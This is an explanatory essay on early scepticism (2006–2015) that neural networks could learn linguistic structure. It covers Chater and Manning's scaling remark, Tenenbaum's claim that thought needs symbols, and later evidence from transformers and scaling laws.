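# Early Doubts That Neural Networks Could Learn the Structure of Language, 2006 to 2015, and How They Have Fared

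## Neural networks and theories of grammar before 2015

A neural network is a computing system that learns a task from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers until its outputs are close to the right ones. Neural networks now power the most successful language technology, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce fluent, grammatical text on almost any subject. Few specialists in language or artificial intelligence expected this in the early 2010s.

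Three groups of researchers published their doubts between 2006 and 2015. Nick Chater and Christopher Manning wrote in *Probabilistic models of language processing and acquisition* (2006) that network models of language learning often scale poorly. Tenenbaum, Kemp and colleagues held in *How to Grow a Mind* (2011) that thought needs symbols and structures. Everaert, Huybregts and colleagues, including the linguist Noam Chomsky, argued in *Structures, Not Strings* (2015) that statistics over strings of words miss the hierarchy that grammar depends on.

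Two research traditions lie behind these doubts. Pater (2018), in *Generative linguistics and neural networks at 60*, dates both to 1957. That year, Chomsky published *Syntactic Structures*, the founding book of generative grammar, and the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt published a short report on the perceptron, the ancestor of today's neural networks. The two men never met, and their two groups of followers had almost no contact for thirty years.

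### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit has a number called its activation, and each connection has a weight that multiplies the signal passing along it. A unit adds up the weighted signals it receives and computes its activation from the sum.

Pater illustrates this with a perceptron that has two input units, one for "black" and one for "star", and a single output unit that switches on when its total input exceeds 0.5. The connection from "black" has a weight of 0.75 and the connection from "star" has a weight of 0.34. A black diamond sends 0.75 to the output unit and a black star sends 1.09, so both switch it on. A white star sends only 0.34 and leaves it off. The network therefore separates black objects from all others, though it could sort the same objects differently if the weights were changed.

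A network learns by searching for good weights. Rosenblatt's procedure compared the network's output with the correct answer and, after each error, adjusted the weights slightly to bring the output closer to that answer. It worked for networks with a single layer of adjustable weights, but such networks cannot represent certain simple categories. In the example, no choice of weights will pick out the objects that are black or stars but not both. Adding another layer of units between input and output, known as a hidden layer, removes this limit but makes learning harder, because the training examples do not specify what the hidden units should do.

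Backpropagation, the method that revived the field in the 1980s, overcomes the difficulty. It passes the error backwards through the network and calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that error. It does not guarantee the best possible weights, but in practice it finds good ones surprisingly often. What the network has learned is stored in the weights, and nobody can read it off as a list of rules. Frank, Monaghan and Tsoukala, in *Neural network models of language acquisition and processing*, describe such knowledge as know-how rather than "know-that".

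Connectionism, the research programme that models the mind with networks of this kind, came into conflict with generative grammar over the English past tense. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to turn verb stems into past-tense forms, using one set of weights for both regular and irregular verbs. Like children, the network first got the irregular verbs right, then produced errors such as "goed", and then recovered. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 with a long critique in which they pointed out, among other things, that the network could represent reversing a word's sounds ("mad" to "dam") as easily as copying them, although no human language has a rule of reversal. As Pater observes, generative critics faulted connectionist models both for failing to learn real linguistic patterns and for being able to learn impossible ones.

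### Predicting the next word

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words, usually by predicting each word from those before it. For decades the standard kind was the n-gram model, which uses only the last few words. A bigram model uses one preceding word, and a trigram model uses two. In its basic form, an n-gram model is little more than a table of counts. If "green" follows one in a thousand occurrences of "the", a bigram model gives "green" a probability of about 0.001 after "the".

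The short window is a weakness. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, give the example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The verb has to agree with "keys", four words back, so a model that counts stretches of fewer than five words cannot use "keys" to choose between "are" and "is". A longer window only partly solves this, because extra words between the noun and the verb can always push the noun outside it, and longer stretches of text are less likely to have occurred before in exactly the same form.

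Chomsky had attacked statistical models of grammar on related grounds in 1957. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but meaningless, while "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is not even grammatical. He reasoned that any statistical model would have to reject both alike, since neither had presumably ever occurred in English. Pater notes that this was wrong as a general claim. In 2000 Fernando Pereira showed that a bigram model over word categories distinguishes the two sentences because, for instance, adjectives come directly before nouns more often than adverbs do. Pater nonetheless allows that Chomsky may have been right to call reducing grammar to n-gram probabilities a dead end.

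*Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) introduced the design now known as the simple recurrent network, which can predict words without a fixed window. It takes in one word at a time. Its context units hold a copy of the hidden units' activations from the previous step. The hidden units combine this copy with the current word, and the network uses the result to predict the next word. Because each hidden state depends partly on the one before it, traces of much earlier words can survive. The training procedure compares each prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights according to the error, so nobody has to label the text.

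For his best-known experiment, Elman wrote a program that generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs. He coded each word as an arbitrary string of digits, unrelated to its meaning or part of speech, and ran the words together without marking where sentences ended. He then trained a network with 150 hidden units on six passes through the resulting stream of 27,354 words.

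Elman's network could not predict the exact next word, since several words were usually possible, but its outputs came close to the true frequencies of the possible successors, with an average similarity of 0.916, where 1 is a perfect match. Elman then averaged the hidden activations for each word and grouped the words by similarity. The groups separated verbs from nouns, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and humans from animals. When he replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", and ran the network on new sentences without further training, "zog" had the same position relative to the other words as "man" had.

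The network had learned categories it was not given, but in a miniature language whose sentences all came from a handful of templates. Elman later used sentences with relative clauses, such as "boys who mary chases feed cats", in which "feed" must agree with "boys" despite the words between them. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had trained the same kind of network on strings of symbols from an artificial grammar, and found that it could learn to recognise the permitted strings perfectly. Both tests used languages with far smaller vocabularies and far less variety than ordinary English.

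### What a speaker knows

Generative grammar starts instead with the knowledge of an adult speaker. It describes that knowledge as an explicit system of rules or operations that should yield all the sentences of a language and nothing else. The knowledge is tacit. Speakers can tell at once that "sleeps lion the" is bad English, but few could say which rule it breaks.

Everaert and colleagues give a small example with two rules. A noun phrase (NP) consists of a determiner (Det) such as "a" or "the" and a noun (N), and a prepositional phrase (PP) may follow. A prepositional phrase consists of a preposition (Prep) and a noun phrase. Applied to "a man on the moon", the rules produce this tree:

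```
        NP
    /   |    \
  Det   N     PP
   |    |    /  \
   a   man Prep  NP
            |   /  \
            on Det  N
                |   |
               the moon
```

The tree contains one noun phrase inside another. The inner one can in turn take a prepositional phrase, so two rules are enough to produce an unlimited number of phrases of unlimited length. The tree also records which words belong together, which word order alone does not determine. For example, "a blue striped suit" has one tree if the suit is both blue and striped, and another if the suit has blue stripes.

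Chomsky's account of how children acquire such a system rests on the poverty of the stimulus, the argument that children know more about grammar than they could learn solely from the language they hear. That language is limited and full of errors, yet nearly all children master the essentials of grammar before they reach school age. Chomsky concluded that children are born with much of this knowledge, which he called Universal Grammar.

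Chater and Manning put the argument in quantitative terms. Suppose that a learner wonders whether the language obeys some constraint, and that every sentence so far has fitted it. If a sentence would fit by chance with probability *p*, then *n* fitting sentences are 1/*p*ⁿ times more probable under a grammar with the constraint than under one without it. But the grammar with the constraint is more complex, and so less probable at the outset. The learner can acquire the constraint from *n* sentences only if 1/*p*ⁿ is large enough to outweigh this lower initial probability.

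The strength of the evidence depends heavily on *p*. To take invented figures, if *p* is 0.9, a hundred sentences favour the constraint by about 38,000 to one, but if *p* is 0.999, because the constraint concerns a rare construction, they favour it by only 1.1 to one. The stimulus may therefore be rich for one part of grammar and poor for another, so the argument has to be made case by case.

Inductive bias is anything other than the data that makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. Tenenbaum and colleagues note that machine learning researchers use this term for what psychologists and linguists call "constraints" and statisticians call "priors". In their example, a child who hears the word "horse" applied to three different horses takes it to mean all horses, although "all horses except Clydesdales" would fit what the child has seen just as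 well.

Every learner needs some such preference. Neural networks have one too, since someone must choose the number of units, their arrangement and the training procedure before learning starts. The traditions disagree about how strong the bias must be and whether any of it must be specific to language.

### Three groups with different aims

The three groups disagreed with each other on central questions, and two of them advocated statistical learning.

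Chater, a psychologist, and Manning, a computational linguist, wanted to bring probability back into the study of language, from which Chomsky's followers had largely driven it out. They attached probabilities to the rules of a symbolic grammar. In "the girl saw the boy with the telescope", either the girl or the boy may have the telescope, and each reading has its own tree. Chater and Manning multiplied the probabilities of all the rules used in each tree. With their illustrative numbers, the reading in which the girl uses the telescope has a probability of 0.00041 and the other 0.00037, so a listener should prefer the first. Such a model learns from data, but the trees and categories are part of its design. Chater and Manning took no side on whether knowledge of language is innate, and they regarded probability as compatible with either view.

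They were also familiar with connectionism. Their sentence about networks that "often scale poorly" cites Elman's 1990 article and a volume on connectionist psycholinguistics that Chater had co-edited. They were writing at a low point for the approach. Frank and colleagues recount that neural networks were popular in cognitive science in the 1990s, but that symbolic probabilistic models overshadowed them from the early 2000s.

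The second group, led by the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, sought a broader theory of how people learn so much from so little, in every domain from word meanings to cause and effect. Tenenbaum and colleagues placed their approach between two older ones. In their account, nativists assumed rich symbolic knowledge but hardly any learning, while connectionists assumed powerful learning but only unstructured knowledge, stored as weights. The group proposed combining statistical inference with structured representations such as trees, graphs and grammars. It also argued that a learner could acquire very abstract principles from experience, including the concept of causation, which many developmental psychologists took to be inborn.

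Everaert and colleagues rejected this optimism about statistics in *Structures, Not Strings*. They argued that innate structures dedicated to language best explain how children acquire it. They saw the "big data" approach of computational linguistics, by then dominant, as a return to the old belief that speakers learn by analogy and habit. Their objection therefore applied to neural networks and also to much of the statistical work that Chater and Manning had recommended nine years earlier, especially work that relied on the distribution of words in text.

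Futrell and Mahowald collected the three statements in a history of statistical language learning meant to show how far neural models had outperformed expectations. They credit the sentence on scaling to "Chater et al. (2006)", but it comes from the article by Chater and Manning. The statements are good evidence of what well-informed people assumed but weaker evidence of what they predicted, because none of the three articles was mainly about neural networks. Chater and Manning, like Tenenbaum's group, give connectionism only a sentence or two.

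### What a network could write in 2011

The best network output of the period helps explain the doubts. In *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011) trained what they believed to be the largest recurrent network application to date. Earlier theoretical work had explained why such networks were so hard to train. The error signal usually fades as it travels back through many time steps, and occasionally explodes, so the network fails to learn connections between distant parts of a text. Most researchers had given up on the design. Sutskever and his co-authors used a new training method and a modified network with 4.9 million weights, which predicted text one character at a time. Training took about five days on eight graphics processors.

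The researchers gave the network trained on Wikipedia the opening words "The meaning of life is" and let it continue. They picked the most intriguing sample from fewer than ten. It includes the sentence "The wild pasteured with consistent street forests were incorporated by the 15th century BE".

The network had nonetheless learned English spelling from nothing but a stream of characters, and it usually closed the brackets it had opened, sometimes 30 characters later. A character n-gram model would have needed sequences of 31 characters to do that. The network also responded sensibly to a name that was not in its training data. After "(ABC et al", it continued with a comma, a year and a closing bracket, as in a citation. Without the opening bracket, it put the year in its own brackets. On Wikipedia text, it predicted characters slightly better than the best comparable single model, at 1.60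 bits per character against 1.66 (lower is better), though a compression program that combined many models did better, at 1.51.

Sutskever and colleagues called such networks "surprisingly good language models" and their output "mostly grammatical". The praise was fair compared with earlier work, but a sceptic could have read the same output as proof that the approach produced the look of English without its structure. Sutskever and colleagues guessed that networks with millions of units and billions of connections might possibly perform even better through brute force alone, but this would take considerably more computing power than they had.

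## Chater and Manning's claim that network models of language learning scale poorly

Chater and Manning's remark about connectionism is one sentence in a passage about a wider failure to make computers learn the grammar of real languages from raw text, meaning sentences without their parse trees. Researchers had succeeded with small artificial languages built from phrase-structure rules, like the two rules behind "a man on the moon", but ran into "profound difficulties" with real text. Most computational linguists therefore trained their systems on sentences that people had parsed by hand, although Chater and Manning pointed out that a child presumably has no such trees to learn from.

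Chater and Manning wrote that "Connectionism is no panacea here", where "here" refers to the problem of learning from raw text, which other methods had also failed to solve. They added that connectionist simulations typically used small artificial languages and, despite their psychological interest, "often scale poorly".

Manning's *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (2022) describes the same impasse from the engineers' side. In the early 1990s, a text collection usually held a few tens of millions of words at most. Researchers built models from these collections largely by counting, and their early attempts to learn the structure of language this way were "fairly unsuccessful". Most of the field turned to building treebanks, which are collections of hand-parsed sentences, and trained programs to parse new text in the same way.

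### Four senses of "scale"

A language-learning method scales well if it keeps working, with a practical amount of computation, as the vocabulary, the amount of text or the complexity of the sentences grows. Scaling also depends on whether the method keeps improving as it gets more data or soon stops.

In 2006, the evidence on scaling was clearest for vocabulary and text. Elman's 1990 network had learned 29 words from a stream of 27,354. Later simulations came closer to real speech but still simplified it. Frank and colleagues describe a network that Reali, Christiansen and Monaghan trained in 2003 on more than ten thousand recorded utterances to children. The researchers replaced every word with its category, such as noun or verb, to keep the network small.

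Network models of language had to be kept small because the number of weights grows with the vocabulary. A network that predicts words usually has one output unit per word, and every hidden unit connects to all of them. With 150 hidden units, as in Elman's network, a vocabulary of 29 words needs 4,350 weights in that layer, while a vocabulary of 31,000 needs 4.65 million. A realistic vocabulary also requires far more training text, so the computation needed for training grows with the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text.

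Complex sentences caused a different problem. In "the cook who the thief who the wife loved robbed served food", one relative clause sits inside another. A recurrent network represents both clauses in the same hidden units, where they interfere with each other. Its predictions get worse with each added level of embedding. People also find such sentences hard, and Frank and colleagues count this similarity in the networks' favour. A simulation that scales poorly in this sense could therefore still interest a psychologist.

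In their sentence, Chater and Manning cited two works that support the statement about small artificial languages, but none for the statement about poor scaling. Nobody had yet systematically measured how a network's predictions improved with more data. Most networks had never been tested on a full natural language, so they had not been shown to fail at one.

There were exceptions, one of them partly Chater's own work. Frank and colleagues report that Cairns, Shillcock, Chater and Levy scaled up a network like Elman's in 1997, and that it learned to find word boundaries in transcripts of real speech to children. Chater and Manning did not discuss the first neural language model, which Manning's *History of Natural Language Processing* (2026) dates to 2000. Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues trained it on 32 million tokens (running words) of real text with a vocabulary of 31,000, though it used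 only a fixed window of preceding words.

### Clustering words by context

Chater and Manning contrasted networks with distributional methods, which group words according to the other words that appear near them. For example, a program might be given three invented sentences: "the dog sees a cat", "the cat sees a dog" and "a dog hears the cat". It counts which words come directly before and after each word of interest.

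| | after "the" | after "a" | after "dog" | after "cat" | before "the" | before "a" | before "sees" | before "hears" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| cat | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| sees | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| hears | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a list of numbers, or vector, and the program compares the vectors. A common measure of similarity is the cosine, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For "dog" and "cat" the products add up to 5 and the lengths are √7 and √6, so the cosine is 5/6.48, or about 0.77. For "sees" and "hears" it is 0.29, and for any noun paired with any verb it is 0. A program that groups the most similar words first will put the two nouns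 together and the two verbs together, without being given the categories of noun and verb. The verbs match less well mainly because "hears" occurs only once, a problem that more text would fix.

Redington, Chater and Finch had applied the method to a large collection of real English in 1998. According to Frank and colleagues, the three researchers counted how often each of the 150 most frequent words appeared in the four positions up to two words before or after each of 1,000 words. That makes 600,000 counts, however much text is used. The resulting clusters separated nouns from verbs and, within the nouns, fruits from animals.

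### Klein and Manning's parser

Learning word categories is still a long way from learning sentence structure. For learning structure, Chater and Manning pointed to a parser that Manning and Dan Klein developed between 2002 and 2004, which extended clustering from words to phrases.

One of their examples is "factory payrolls fell in September". The program treats every stretch of words as a possible phrase and uses both the words in it and its context, meaning the words on either side. "In September" stands between "fell" and the end of the sentence, where "sharply" or "last week" could also stand, so it is probably a unit. "Payrolls fell in" stands between "factory" and "September", where few other stretches appear, so it probably isn't one. Linguists use a similar test for phrases when they check whether a single word can replace a longer stretch.

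A second component learned which words depend on which, as "factory" depends on "payrolls". Because counting words that occur together was not enough, Klein and Manning also built in preferences for links between nearby words and for words with few dependents. The program began with rough probabilities, used them to parse the text, re-estimated them from those parses and repeated the cycle.

The two components worked better together than either alone. Compared with English text parsed by hand, the parser's trees were correct on over 80% of constituency decisions (whether a stretch of words forms a phrase). The program learned without hand-parsed examples and needed surprisingly little text.

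Chater and Manning called this a "promising demonstration" but admitted that most linguistic theories use richer structures than such trees, and that getting from sentences to meanings remained an open problem. The test was also easier than the percentage suggests, because Klein and Manning ran their main experiments on newspaper sentences of ten words or fewer and gave the program each word's part of speech instead of the word itself. Their parser worked on real language, unlike most of the networks, but it had not scaled very far either.

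### From recurrent networks to the transformer

Networks of Elman's type proved useful on real text within a few years. Mikolov, Karafiát, Burget and colleagues applied one to speech recognition in *Recurrent neural network based language model* (2010). A speech recogniser needs a language model to choose between phrases that sound alike, such as "recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach". On recordings of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*, the recogniser made about 18% fewer word errors with the recurrent network than with an n-gram model trained on the same amount of text.

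Larger gains followed when researchers used networks to recognize the sounds themselves. According to Manning's 2026 lecture, the older statistical method got 27.4% and 23.6% of words wrong on two standard tests, compared with 18.5% and 16.1% for a 2012 neural network and 8.0% and 5.5% for a 2017 one. These figures concern sound, not grammar, but they showed that networks could benefit from large collections of data.

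Futrell and Mahowald credit the change in the networks' fortunes to new techniques and, above all, to more computing power. Graphics processors, designed for video games, carry out many multiplications at once, and a neural network consists mostly of multiplications. Recurrent networks could exploit this only in part, because of the way they compute each hidden state:

*h*ₜ = tanh(*Wx*ₜ + *Uh*ₜ₋₁ + *b*)

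Here *x*ₜ is the vector for the current word, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state, *W* and *U* are tables of weights, *b* is a list of constants, and tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. The network cannot compute the hundredth state before the ninety-ninth, however many processors are available. It must also fit everything it retains about earlier words into a single vector. The translation networks of 2014 had to pack a whole German sentence into such a vector before producing the first English word, and Manning calls this point the "bottleneck".

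The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, has no such bottleneck. It relies on an operation called attention. For each word position, the network computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at every position it is allowed to use, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. The new vector for that position is the weighted average of the values.

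Suppose a transformer is given "The keys to the cabinet" and predicts the next word. If the position of "cabinet" gives "keys" a weight of 0.6, then 60% of the new vector at that position comes from "keys", just as it would if the two words were neighbours. A transformer repeats this operation over many layers. During training it can process all the positions in a text at once, which suits graphics processors.

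Researchers overcame the problem that Chater and Manning had described, learning from raw text, only later. Manning recounts that they widely adopted neural networks from 2013 but still trained them on labelled examples, one task at a time. "Everything changed in 2018", he writes, when large networks began to learn from raw text alone and could then adapt to many tasks with little further training. These networks learned by predicting either the next word or a word that the researchers had hidden. In 1990, Elman had already trained a network to predict the next word, but the new networks had a better design and far more text.

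| Year | Model | Type | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Elman's network | neural | 27,354 words |
| 2000 | Bengio's model | neural | 32 million tokens |
| 2007 | Google's translation model | n-gram, up to five words | 2 trillion tokens |
| 2018 | BERT | neural (transformer) | 3.3 billion tokens |
| from 2020 | GPT-3 and its successors | neural (transformer) | up to trillions of tokens |

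The figures from 2000 onwards, which come mostly from Manning's lecture, show that more text alone does not explain the progress in language models. The 2007 n-gram model was trained on about 600 times as much text as BERT, yet BERT and its contemporaries transformed the field. The extra text only improved the n-gram model's counts for sequences of up to five words. Manning says that earlier language models lacked computing power, flexibility and data.

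Transformers learn to predict words and do not produce a grammar or a set of trees, so they did not solve the problem in the form Klein and Manning had worked on. Manning has since reported that transformers represent much of the syntax internally.

### How prediction improves with size

Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, made the measurements that nobody had in 2006. They trained many transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text and recorded the loss of each. The loss is the average surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. It fell along a smooth curve:

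*L* = (*N*c / *N*)^0.076

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of weights and *N*c is a constant. The formula holds if the model has enough text and training time. The loss follows similar curves as the amount of text increases, with an exponent of 0.095, and as computing power increases, with an exponent of 0.050. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

The exponents are small, so each improvement requires a much larger increase in scale than the one before. Ten times as many weights reduce the loss by 16%, ten times as much text by 20% and ten times as much computing power by 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much computing power. The curves cannot continue downwards forever, because nobody can predict real text perfectly.

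The regularity mattered as much as the size of the gains, because researchers could now use small models to estimate how well a large one would perform before training it. They still had to decide how to divide computing power between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed a model four times as large that had used the same computing power but much less text.

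By 2026, networks had long since succeeded at every scale that the simulations of 2006 had left untested. The models in Manning's lecture have more than 100 billion weights and learned from over a trillion tokens. Futrell and Mahowald describe the output of current chatbots as highly fluent and grammatical, though not always perfectly humanlike. The remaining limits are that language models work best in English and the other languages with enormous amounts of text online, and that they need far more language than a child hears.

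### What Manning and Chater said later

Manning himself took up neural networks around 2010, four years after the article with Chater, according to Stanford Engineering's profile of him, *Laying the foundation for today's generative AI*. He and his students used them to analyse the structure and meaning of sentences, and later worked on word vectors and a simple form of attention. His Stanford colleague Percy Liang recalls "fierce resistance" to neural networks among language researchers in the early 2010s, so Manning took them up well before most of his field.

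In 2022 Manning called the breakthroughs of the previous decade "dramatic and quite surprising". He also expected large models to continue to lack a human-level capacity for careful logical or causal reasoning, a forecast that their later successes in mathematics have made out of date. On scale, he has reversed the position he and Chater took in 2006. Neural networks "scale better" than systems built from explicit symbols, according to a slide in his 2026 lecture.

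Chater has also been impressed, but with larger reservations. In The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 175 Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater on The Language Game* (2023), a podcast recorded soon after ChatGPT appeared, he called the technology behind GPT-3 and ChatGPT an astounding achievement. He said people had thought neural networks were interesting but fairly limited until a breakthrough that hardly anyone had expected. But he thought the models were cutting, pasting and blending text from the web with great sophistication, without any understanding of the world. As evidence, he said that GPT-3 would give a number when asked how many eyes a foot has. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so this example is a poor guide to the models of 2026.

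None of Chater's reservations concerned scale or grammar. Christiansen, who had co-edited the volume on connectionist psycholinguistics with him, went further on The Jim Rutt Show. He had noticed that the models' output was almost always grammatical and took this as proof that a learner can acquire grammar from experience alone, if it gets far more experience than people do.

### A report or a forecast

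Chater and Manning's remark was a fair description of psychologists' simulations in 2006. Even Futrell and Mahowald call the worries about scaling "well-justified". By writing "typically" and "often", Chater and Manning allowed for exceptions such as Bengio's model and the work on word boundaries. But they were wrong to present poor scaling as something observed, because nobody had tried to scale up most of the networks.

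The claim was wrong as a forecast about neural networks in general, and Manning's own work was helping to disprove it within a few years. It would have been more accurate as a forecast about only the recurrent networks that he and Chater knew. Kaplan and his co-authors also tested the LSTM, an improved recurrent design. It predicted words near the start of a passage as well as a transformer did, but its predictions stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens of context, while the transformer's kept improving.

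Little in the wording suggests that Chater and Manning meant to make a prediction. They wrote in the present tense about existing simulations, and neither their conclusion nor their list of open questions mentions the future of neural networks. Futrell and Mahowald read more into the sentence than it states when they cite it as representative of researchers who were "deeply skeptical" that networks trained end to end would succeed on interesting linguistic tasks.

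Chater and Manning gave Klein and Manning's parser a long paragraph and its own figure, which shows where they expected progress. Sixteen years later, Manning's history of the field left the parser out and was mostly about neural networks. The idea behind context clustering did better. Frank and colleagues note that networks trained on very large collections of text group words by meaning and grammatical category, much as Elman's network did with 29 words. The networks learn these groupings from the words that occur nearby, the same evidence that Redington, Chater and Finch counted with a hand-written program.

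## Tenenbaum's claim that thought needs symbols and structures

Chater and Manning doubted that network models would handle real language. Tenenbaum's group thought that networks stored the wrong kind of knowledge, a problem that larger networks would not obviously solve.

Near the end of their 2011 article, Tenenbaum and colleagues discuss how the brain might carry out the computations they propose. They write that the biggest remaining obstacle is to understand how neural circuits could represent structured symbolic knowledge. Connectionist models, they say, "sidestep these challenges by denying that brains actually encode such rich knowledge". In their view, this conflicts with a strong consensus that "symbols and structures are essential for thought".

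A symbol here is a discrete unit that can recur in different combinations, such as the word "horse" or the category of noun phrases. A structure is an arrangement of such units, such as a tree, a graph or a grammar. The sentence is about brains and includes no example of a task at which a network would fail, but the rest of the article explains why a learner might need symbols.

### From a few examples to structured knowledge

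Tenenbaum's argument starts from how little evidence people need to learn something new. Two-year-olds can use a new word like "hairbrush" after seeing a few examples. When adults see three computer-drawn alien objects called "tufas", almost all agree on which other objects are tufas. Children also infer causes from a handful of events, far too few to calculate a reliable correlation.

If people conclude more than the data tell them, something else must make up the difference. Tenenbaum and colleagues express this with Bayes's rule:

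*P*(*h*|*d*) ∝ *P*(*d*|*h*) × *P*(*h*)

The probability of a hypothesis *h* after seeing the data *d* is proportional to the likelihood (how probable the hypothesis makes the data) multiplied by the prior (how probable the hypothesis was beforehand). In the earlier example, a child has heard "horse" applied to three horses. If one animal in ten were a horse (an invented figure) and "horse" meant "animal", three random examples would all be horses only once in a thousand times, so that meaning has a low likelihood. "All horses except Clydesdales" has a high likelihood but a low prior, because words rarely name such odd categories. Of the three meanings, only "all horses" has both a high likelihood and a high prior.

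A learner cannot list every possible hypothesis with its probability, so its prior knowledge must take a more compact form that generates the hypotheses. With *n* objects there are 2ⁿ possible categories, since each object is either in or out. If a category must contain all the objects below some fork in a tree that always splits in two, only *n* − 1 remain. A cow, a horse, a salmon and a trout can form 16 categories, counting the empty one, but a tree that separates mammals from fish allows only three: the mammals, the fish and all four animals. For 20 objects the numbers are 1,048,576 and 19.

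The group's second example has 16 medical conditions: six diseases and ten symptoms. The learner must find out which conditions cause which by choosing among networks of causal arrows that never form a loop. Once the learner knows which conditions are diseases, and that arrows run only from diseases to symptoms, there are 6 × 10 = 60 possible arrows. Each is present or absent, so there are 2⁶⁰ possible networks, or about 10¹⁸. The last column of the table below shows how many observations the learner would need if each one ruled out half of the remaining networks.

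| What the learner knows in advance | Possible networks | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows never form a loop | about 10⁴⁶ | 153 |
| Arrows run only from diseases to symptoms | about 10²³ | 76 |
| The same, and which conditions are diseases | about 10¹⁸ | 60 |

A learner can also acquire such a restriction from experience. Tenenbaum and colleagues describe a program meant to reconstruct the disease network from patients' records. A version that did not use classes needed 1,000 patients to recover the network perfectly, and with 20 it found almost nothing. A second version could also sort the conditions into classes. It found the two classes from 20 patients, without being given the number of classes, and recovered the network almost perfectly from 80. The group calls this effect "the blessing of abstraction".

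The final step, that connectionists avoid the problem, is the weakest. Neural circuits have to represent symbols only if thought uses symbols, which the connectionists disputed. The appeal to consensus does not settle this either. Rogers and McClelland (2014) write that the symbol-processing view largely shaped cognitive psychology from the late 1950s through the 1970s, well before the 2011 *Science* article. That article also cites a critique that seven opponents published in 2010.

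### Whether fewer hypotheses mean better learning

Tenenbaum and colleagues state that a learner can be expected to generalise more accurately when its set of hypotheses is smaller, provided that the truth lies in or near the set. Large neural networks seem to break this rule. They can represent a vast range of patterns, often enough to memorise all their training examples, yet they still do well on new ones.

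Textbooks traditionally taught that a model's error on new examples first falls as it gains adjustable weights and then rises, because the model starts to fit chance patterns in its training data. The error peaks around the point where the model has just enough weights to fit every training example exactly. In many networks, it then falls again as researchers add more weights, sometimes below its earlier minimum. This pattern is called double descent.

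At the peak, there may be only one way to fit all the examples, however contorted. With more weights there are many ways, and the training procedure favours some of them. Suppose a model has two weights and one training example, which it fits whenever the weights add up to 2. The pairs (1, 1), (2, 0) and (10, −8) all work. Standard training that starts from (0, 0) changes both weights equally, so it arrives at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest sum of squares, even though the others are still possible. In larger models, small weights tend to give smoother predictions that depend less on chance details of the data.

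*Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) attributes the second fall in error to well-chosen inductive biases of this sort. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls them soft inductive biases and argues that there is no need to restrict the hypotheses at all. It also reproduces double descent in simple linear models, so the effect is not unique to neural networks.

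A standard result in learning theory shows how little a soft preference can cost. If a learner picks a hypothesis that fits *m* random examples, then with 95% confidence its error rate on new examples is at most

(ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + 3) / *m*

where *P*(*h*) is the weight that the learner gave the hypothesis in advance. Suppose that there are 1,000 objects and 100 examples, and that the true category is a branch of the tree. A learner that considers only the 999 branches, all equally likely, gets a limit of 9.9%. A learner that treats all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ categories as equally likely gets a limit above 100%, which guarantees nothing. But a learner that divides half of its weight among the branches and spreads the other half over everything else gets a limit of 10.6%. It does almost as well as the restricted learner, and with enough data it could also learn a category that is not in the tree.

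Learning therefore depends on how much weight the learner gives to the right hypotheses, and the number of wrong ones matters little in itself. Tenenbaum and colleagues came close to saying this. They noted that constraints are often a matter of degree and that they used all-or-nothing ones because these are easiest to understand. Their program with classes learned faster than the one without, even though it had many more degrees of freedom. Double descent therefore refutes a cruder claim than the one they made. It does weaken the case for symbols, since a general preference for simple solutions can guide learning in some of the ways that the group attributed to trees and graphs. But this does not establish that such a preference is enough to learn a word from three examples.

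### Three meanings of "essential"

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explaining an information-processing system. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level concerns the procedures and representations it uses to solve it, and the implementation level concerns the physical neurons or circuits that carry them out. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, illustrate the difference with Marr's example of bird flight. Aerodynamics explains why wings produce lift, while feathers, muscles and bones explain how a bird flies.

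The claim that thought needs symbols can mean at least three things. It may mean that symbols describe what the mind computes. A grammar could correctly describe which sentences people accept even if nothing in their brains resembled a grammatical rule. It may mean that the mechanism itself contains symbols, so that some brain states act as units that the brain combines and recombines. Or it may mean that a learner must have symbols before it starts learning.

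The success of neural networks can directly refute only the claim about built-in symbols. A single system that thinks in the relevant sense, and whose designers gave it no symbols, would be a counterexample, though human children might still need built-in symbols. Success alone cannot settle whether the mechanism contains symbols, because a network may develop them during training, so researchers have to examine its internal workings. The claim about description is even harder to refute this way, because if a network adds correctly, arithmetic describes what it computes.

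The claim by Tenenbaum's group was mainly about mechanism, since the disputed sentence is about what brains "actually encode". The group was more flexible about what must be built in. It granted that some aspects of mental representation are surely innate, but argued that a learner could in principle acquire even the concept of causation. Its programs still started with a built-in symbolic language for constructing trees, graphs or logical laws, and learned which of these structures to use.

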